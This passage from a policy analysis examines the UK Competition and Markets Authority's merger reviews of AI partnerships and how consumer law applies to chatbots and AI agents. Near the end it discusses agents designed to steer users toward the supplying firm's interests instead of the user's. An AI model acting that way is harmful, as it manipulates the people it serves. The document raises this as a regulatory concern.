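| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Met: Microsoft took over the core team, its know-how and access to its technology | Met: over 25% of UK visits to chatbot websites | Reviewed and cleared on competition grounds |
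| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Failed both tests | Outside merger control |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Failed: no material influence | Not decisive | Outside merger control |

The CMA could not review either Anthropic partnership under merger law, for different reasons. It found that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic. It did not need to decide whether Amazon, which had invested $4 billion, had such influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70m threshold of the time and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. The hybrid test, which came into force a few months later, requires no overlap between the companies, so Amazon's large share of UK cloud services might have been enough to meet it. The CMA would still have had to show material influence.

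Inflection differs from the other cases because Microsoft bought neither the company nor a controlling stake in it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI work. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Inflection continued as a separate company.

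The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains why the hiring could be a merger. An "enterprise" in UK law is a business activity, or part of one, and need not be a company. The CMA asks whether what was transferred allows the activity to continue under its new owner. Chatbots and models go out of date quickly unless someone keeps developing them, so the CMA considered the development team the core of the business. The same people could continue Inflection's product plans inside Microsoft. The CMA added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough even without a licence or other assets.

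The ruling that hiring can count as a merger is probably the most useful of the five for future cases. Otherwise, a large company could avoid merger review by taking everything valuable in a lab without buying the company itself.

The CMA also applied the share-of-supply test inventively to Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had so few users that it added between 0% and 5% to Microsoft's share. The combined share passed 25% because the CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's activities, on the grounds that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft had gained that influence in 2019, and the CMA could no longer review it in its own right.

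The CMA then decided the competition question in Microsoft's favour because Pi was a weak competitor. Pi had not built or kept a large audience, and rivals told the CMA that they did not see its emphasis on emotional intelligence as much of a threat. Competitors could copy most of the features Inflection was developing if customers came to want them. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and the potential customers the CMA spoke to saw no reason to prefer Inflection to established suppliers. Losing Inflection as a competitor would therefore do customers little harm. This was the only one of the five cases in which the CMA got as far as considering the effect on competition.

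### Political pressure

Foxglove, a campaign group critical of large technology firms, complained that the CMA had left the OpenAI case undecided for more than a year and then, within weeks of a former Amazon boss becoming its chair, found nothing to act on.

The CMA was under pressure from the government. In October 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, suggested to investors that it was not taking economic growth seriously enough. In January 2025 the government removed its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and replaced him on an interim basis with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in the UK. A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* quotes the Chancellor's complaint that Bokkerink did not share the government's "strategic direction".

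The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records the launch of the formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and the decision the next day. The CMA had been collecting evidence since December 2023, so the launch was mostly a formality.

Other dates are more favourable to the CMA. It had finished reviewing all four other deals before Bokkerink left, and three of them before Starmer's speech, so its caution about jurisdiction came before the pressure. Gurr's past at Amazon is also a weak explanation, since Amazon is Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing and had no obvious reason to want this partnership left alone, though it might welcome a lenient precedent for its own stake in Anthropic. Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new compute terms in the same week that the government replaced the chair, so one would expect a decision soon afterwards whether the new terms or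 political pressure prompted it.

The critics' better argument concerns the legal standard. At Phase 1 the CMA did not need to be sure that Microsoft had de facto control; it only had to find that this "may be the case". It had found a high degree of influence and had said that there was no "bright line" between that and de facto control, so a bolder authority could probably have justified an in-depth investigation. The CMA's reading of the evidence is defensible and can be explained without political pressure, but the case was close enough that pressure could have affected the outcome without showing in the reasoning.

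Delay may have mattered more than politics. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* notes that important terms of the partnership changed during the investigation, potentially in response to it. If so, the CMA achieved something useful without winning the case, because OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft. But OpenAI's need for chips also gave both companies a commercial reason to make the same change, and nobody outside the companies can say how much the CMA contributed.

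There is clearer evidence that the CMA's merger work has changed since then. Macfarlanes' *The likely implications for UK competition policy of Andy Burnham's premiership*, written in summer 2026, describes the CMA as reviewing fewer deals, approving more of them informally and having cleared some that might have needed remedies a few years earlier. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes* likewise reports that interventions have fallen sharply. MPs on the Business and Trade Committee confirmed Gurr as permanent chair but had reservations about how rarely the CMA was intervening in mergers. Gurr has since agreed to stay out of any decision on whether to give Amazon strategic market status.

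### Plans to change the tests

The government wants companies to predict more easily whether the CMA can review their deals. In January 2026 it proposed closed lists of factors the CMA may consider when applying the share-of-supply and material influence tests. The share-of-supply list would include value, cost, price and quantity, according to Weil's *UK Government Sets Out CMA Reform Agenda*. At present the CMA can use any measure it considers appropriate.

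The drafting could have mattered in the Inflection case, where the CMA established jurisdiction by counting visits to websites. Under a closed list, Microsoft could have argued about whether a visit to a free chatbot is a "quantity" of anything supplied. For material influence, the important question for AI is how much weight the CMA could still give to compute contracts, which in several partnerships constrain the lab more than shares do. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* predicts little practical difference because so many of the existing factors would remain on the lists. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* also says the proposals are unlikely to reduce the risk of intervention by much.

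A second government proposal, which may matter more, would replace the independent panels that now decide Phase 2 cases with committees of the CMA's board, joined by outside experts. If the CMA had referred Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI to Phase 2 in 2025, people independent of its leadership would have decided the outcome. Under the new model, board appointments would matter much more, and so would Foxglove's complaint. The government has promised safeguards to keep decisions independent of ministers.

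The consultation closed on 31 March 2026, and the King's Speech in May included a Competition Reform Bill that would clarify the jurisdiction tests. Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer as prime minister. Macfarlanes thought a full reversal of the CMA's recent merger reforms was unlikely, though it expected Burnham to be warier of large technology firms. At the end of October, ministers were still analysing the responses, according to the UK government's page for *Refining our competition regime*. The existing tests apply until Parliament changes them.

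Published decisions do not reliably show whether the CMA has looked at other AI partnerships since March 2025, because it now deals with more mergers through private briefing papers, which need not lead to a public case. For example, the CMA considered Microsoft's briefing of February 2023, took no action, and described it in a published decision only two years later.

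## Transparency and accountability under consumer law

The access, diversity, choice and fair dealing principles protect buyers indirectly, by keeping sellers under pressure from rivals. Transparency and accountability concern what a firm owes its customers directly, and the CMA can enforce consumer law that has fairly similar requirements.

### The harms

The CMA expected foundation models to harm consumers in two ways. Some firms would deliberately use them for deceptive practices that predate AI, such as fake reviews, hidden advertising and subscription traps, where a subscription is easy to start and hard to cancel. Models make some of these practices cheaper. A restaurant that once had to pay people for five hundred fake reviews can generate them in minutes, each in a different voice. Other firms would harm consumers by accident, when a model invents a price, a product feature or a refund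 right and a customer relies on it.

People are more likely to rely on a false answer if they don't know where it came from. The CMA cited a 2023 official survey in which only 17% of adults could often recognise when they were using AI. In the same year, a Stanford University index gave deployers an average of 85% for making AI clear in their user interfaces. Both figures are old, but the gap suggests that displaying a notice is much easier than getting people to absorb it. Developers also told the CMA that users trusted outputs too much even with a disclaimer.

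The CMA most wanted to reject the argument that a business isn't responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, and it cited Air Canada as an example. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger to book a full-price ticket after a death in the family and claim the bereavement discount later. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow this. It then argued before a Canadian small-claims tribunal that the chatbot was, in effect, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, but the CMA was worried that other businesses would also deny responsibility for their tools and that consumers would stop trusting them.

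### Many hands

Air Canada ran the website and wrote the refund policy, so the tribunal had little trouble deciding whom to blame. With more firms involved it gets harder. The CMA set out three simplified supply structures:

| Structure | What the developer knows and controls | What the deployer knows and controls | What must pass between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated firm | Everything from training data to the finished product | The same firm | Nothing between firms; the user still needs to know the product's limits |
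| Model reached through an API or licence | Original training, and access to the model | Its own data for adapting the model, and the business setting | How the developer trained the model, and its known risks and biases |
| Open-source model | Original training, but little after release | Its own changes, added data and use of the model | Documentation published with the model |

Suppose a British airline's chatbot gives a customer wrong information, as Air Canada's did. If one firm had built the whole system, it could trace the error through its own records and would have no supplier to blame.

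If the airline rents the model through an API, the cause could lie with the airline or the developer. The airline may have given the chatbot an out-of-date policy, or the model may tend to invent an answer when the policy doesn't cover the question. The airline can test whether the model invents answers, but it can't examine the original training to find out why. One stakeholder told the CMA that a deployer has to work out how people will use the system, what could go wrong, how accurate it must be and how much human review it needs. The deployer can put contractual obligations on the developer for whatever it can't control itself.

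Developers usually pass information down in a model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses and limitations. The CMA heard that clients and investors press developers for performance figures, but that developers face less pressure to disclose weaknesses. For this reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, has argued that regulators should make such disclosures compulsory.

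The developer of an open-source model provides most of the information once, at release, and may never learn that the airline is using the model. If the airline's own changes caused the false refund advice, only the airline can find that out.

Stakeholders disagreed about whether open release helps accountability. One developer argued that the maker of a closed model can add safety systems at several layers and watch for misuse. It said a bad actor can remove the safeguards from an open model and run it on private hardware where nobody can monitor it. Another stakeholder replied that published documentation lets outsiders examine a model and report its faults. The research group EleutherAI argued that many claims about a model can't be verified without access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

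The CMA did not favour either open or closed models, and the arguments for each mostly concern different users. Monitoring matters most against fraudsters, who would ignore the principles anyway. An airline is easy to find and fine whichever kind of model it uses, and an open model gives it a better chance of checking what it is buying. Open release therefore probably helps ordinary businesses, provided the documentation is good and someone at the company can understand it.

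### The binding duties

Consumer law concerns how a trader treated a customer, so it mostly doesn't matter which firm's component failed. The CMA (2026) summarised the relevant duties in a November statement on Meta's new AI agent, and they fit the transparency and accountability principles reasonably well.

Traders must treat people fairly, act in good faith and protect their customers' interests appropriately, which is the nearest legal equivalent of the accountability principle. The DMCC Act bans them from misleading people, either by what they say or by leaving out key information, and this covers much of the transparency principle. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires their terms and conditions to be fair, so an airline couldn't safely rely on small print that disclaims everything its chatbot says.

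The match is imperfect in two places. Under the transparency principle, deployers should make it clear whenever someone is using a service based on a foundation model. In its guidance on AI agents, the CMA asks for that disclosure where dealing with a machine might affect the customer's decisions. This narrower test is more sensible, because few people mind whether software confirms their delivery slot, but many would want to know if software is recommending their pension.

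The other mismatch is between developer and deployer. Consumer law protects consumers, so an airline has no general right under it to a decent model card and has to bargain for one. The law firm Cooley (2026) reads the CMA's guidance as placing liability on the business that deploys the AI, not on the model's developer. This helps the passenger, who has one obvious firm to pursue, and gives the deployer a reason to demand better information. But a corner shop that has accepted a cloud company's standard terms lacks the bargaining power to get it. Weak competition among suppliers therefore makes the accountability principle harder to put into practice.

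### Fines, and how many cases involve AI

Before April 2025, the CMA generally had to take a trader to court to enforce consumer law. Under the DMCC Act, it can now rule on breaches itself, impose fines and order redress, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Actual fines have been far smaller. Emma Cochrane, the CMA's head of consumer protection, reported in *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) that since April 2026 the agency had settled seven cases, imposed fines of just over £11.8m and ordered redress of more than £2.3m.

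By 14 October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under the new powers. Eight concerned online pricing, five concerned reviews, and one concerned Adobe's early termination fees. The other six, opened since April, were into Ryanair, Euro Car Parks, Virgin Atlantic, Trainline, Red Driving School and Microsoft. Only the Microsoft case has a stated connection with AI. The review cases deal with one of the harms the CMA feared AI would make worse, but Cochrane did not link them to AI-written text.

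On 27 July, the CMA opened a case into what Microsoft told customers when it changed its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans, according to *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* (2026). BTW Media reports that from January 2025 existing subscribers received Copilot and other features for the rest of their term, after which their subscriptions would renew automatically at a higher price unless they chose another plan or cancelled. It adds that for a limited time they could keep the old features and price by moving to a "Classic" plan, which was £25 a year cheaper. The CMA is investigating whether Microsoft made that choice clear enough.

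Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* (2026) describes the case as one of the first under UK consumer law to involve an AI product launch. That is true only in a limited sense, because the CMA could have brought the same case if Microsoft had added extra storage instead of Copilot and raised the price. Nobody is accusing Copilot of giving false answers. The CMA has made no finding and has promised an update by the end of 2026. New rules on subscription contracts, due in January 2027, should make such plans easier to leave.

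After 18 months, the CMA had one consumer case connected with AI, and it was not about what an AI system had said or done. It has tried to influence AI products mainly through guidance and private talks.

### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. A business might use one to process refunds, and a consumer might use one to book a holiday.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, deals mainly with agents that businesses use. A firm is responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it, which rules out Air Canada's argument. The CMA also tells firms to train and test agents before release, keep a human checking their work, and fix problems quickly, particularly where an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones. A chatbot that gets the returns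 policy wrong could misinform thousands of customers, many more than an employee might before a manager noticed.

In one of the CMA's examples, a comparison service uses an agent to find deals for customers. The service should disclose how much of the market the agent has searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. Hidden advertising is an old problem that can also arise with agents, because their paid recommendations can look just like honest ones.

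Personal agents increase the risks to consumers because they may hold people's passwords and spend their money. The CMA, Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commission coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to these products. On 16 November they sent a joint letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers, which also set out what they expect from firms (DRCF, 2026).

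The regulators' letter to ministers creates no new duty, but in it they complain that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open", as quoted by Loosemore (2026) in *Latest Agentic Score*. Loosemore thought the government was further behind than the regulators, because no senior figure had published a position on how agents may use public services on people's behalf.

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK eight days after the letter. In its statement that day, the CMA said it had been talking to Meta for several weeks and that Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. It did not say which terms. It also set out what it expects of any personal agent:

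- The supplier should explain the agent's risks and limits at sign-up and again during use, including what follows from giving it more access or more freedom to act.
- Users should be able to control the agent easily.
- The terms should match the marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

The CMA did not approve Muse. It remains in talks with Meta and will review how the product works in practice. It also advised users to check their settings and perhaps start slowly. This is sound advice, but much still depends on the user.

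### Is general consumer law enough?

The best argument for relying on existing law is that it concerns how firms treat people, whatever technology they use. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, an account of a DRCF paper from March 2026, reports that "my agent did it" is no defence. Meta's changes to its terms also show that the CMA can get results before launch without a new statute. The banking trade body UK Finance (2025) warned against adding regulation prematurely. Its members would have to pay for compliance, but the warning is reasonable, because detailed rules written for the agents of 2025 might already look dated.

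The main objection is that nobody has tested the law on agents. The law firm CMS used the words "uncertain and untested" in *AI shopping agents*, written before the CMA published its guidance. The guidance has settled some of the uncertainty, but the CMA has yet to decide a case. In April, the DRCF raised doubts of its own, saying that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). This is compatible with the DRCF's October statement, because the law can apply to agents even if it fits them badly.

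Consumer law fits AI agents worst when no business has misled the customer. For example, a personal agent might book a non-refundable hotel room for the wrong weekend, even though the hotel displayed its terms correctly and the agent's supplier warned at sign-up that the agent makes mistakes. The usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover accommodation for specific dates. The customer could argue that the supplier provided a poor service or used unfair terms, but would have to prove it. Lawyers also don't know whether a court would treat the software as the customer's agent in the legal sense, a question Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* leaves open. If it did, the booking might well bind the customer.

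Rules against misleading omissions assume that a person reads the information before deciding, but people use agents to avoid doing that. The CMA responds by moving the disclosure earlier, to when the user grants permission. This helps, but someone who lets an agent "book travel under £300" can't foresee every contract it might accept. If the seller also uses an agent, as Linklaters imagines in *Custobots and consumer law*, there may be no person reading the information on either side.

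Disclosure also does little to address conflicts of interest. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* describes the concern that firms will design agents to steer users towards whatever suits the firm. The CMA can already act under UK law if a supplier hides this. But a supplier could state that its agent favours commercial partners, and most users would click past the notice. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, an American policy brief from August 2026, instead proposes a duty of loyalty, which would require the agent to serve its user's interests. The British duty of good faith might already require this, but the CMA would have to bring a case to find out.

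Existing law therefore looks adequate for a shop's refund bot, because the shop is responsible for it under the guidance. The case for new rules is stronger for personal agents, mainly because better labelling won't fix honest mistakes or disclosed bias.
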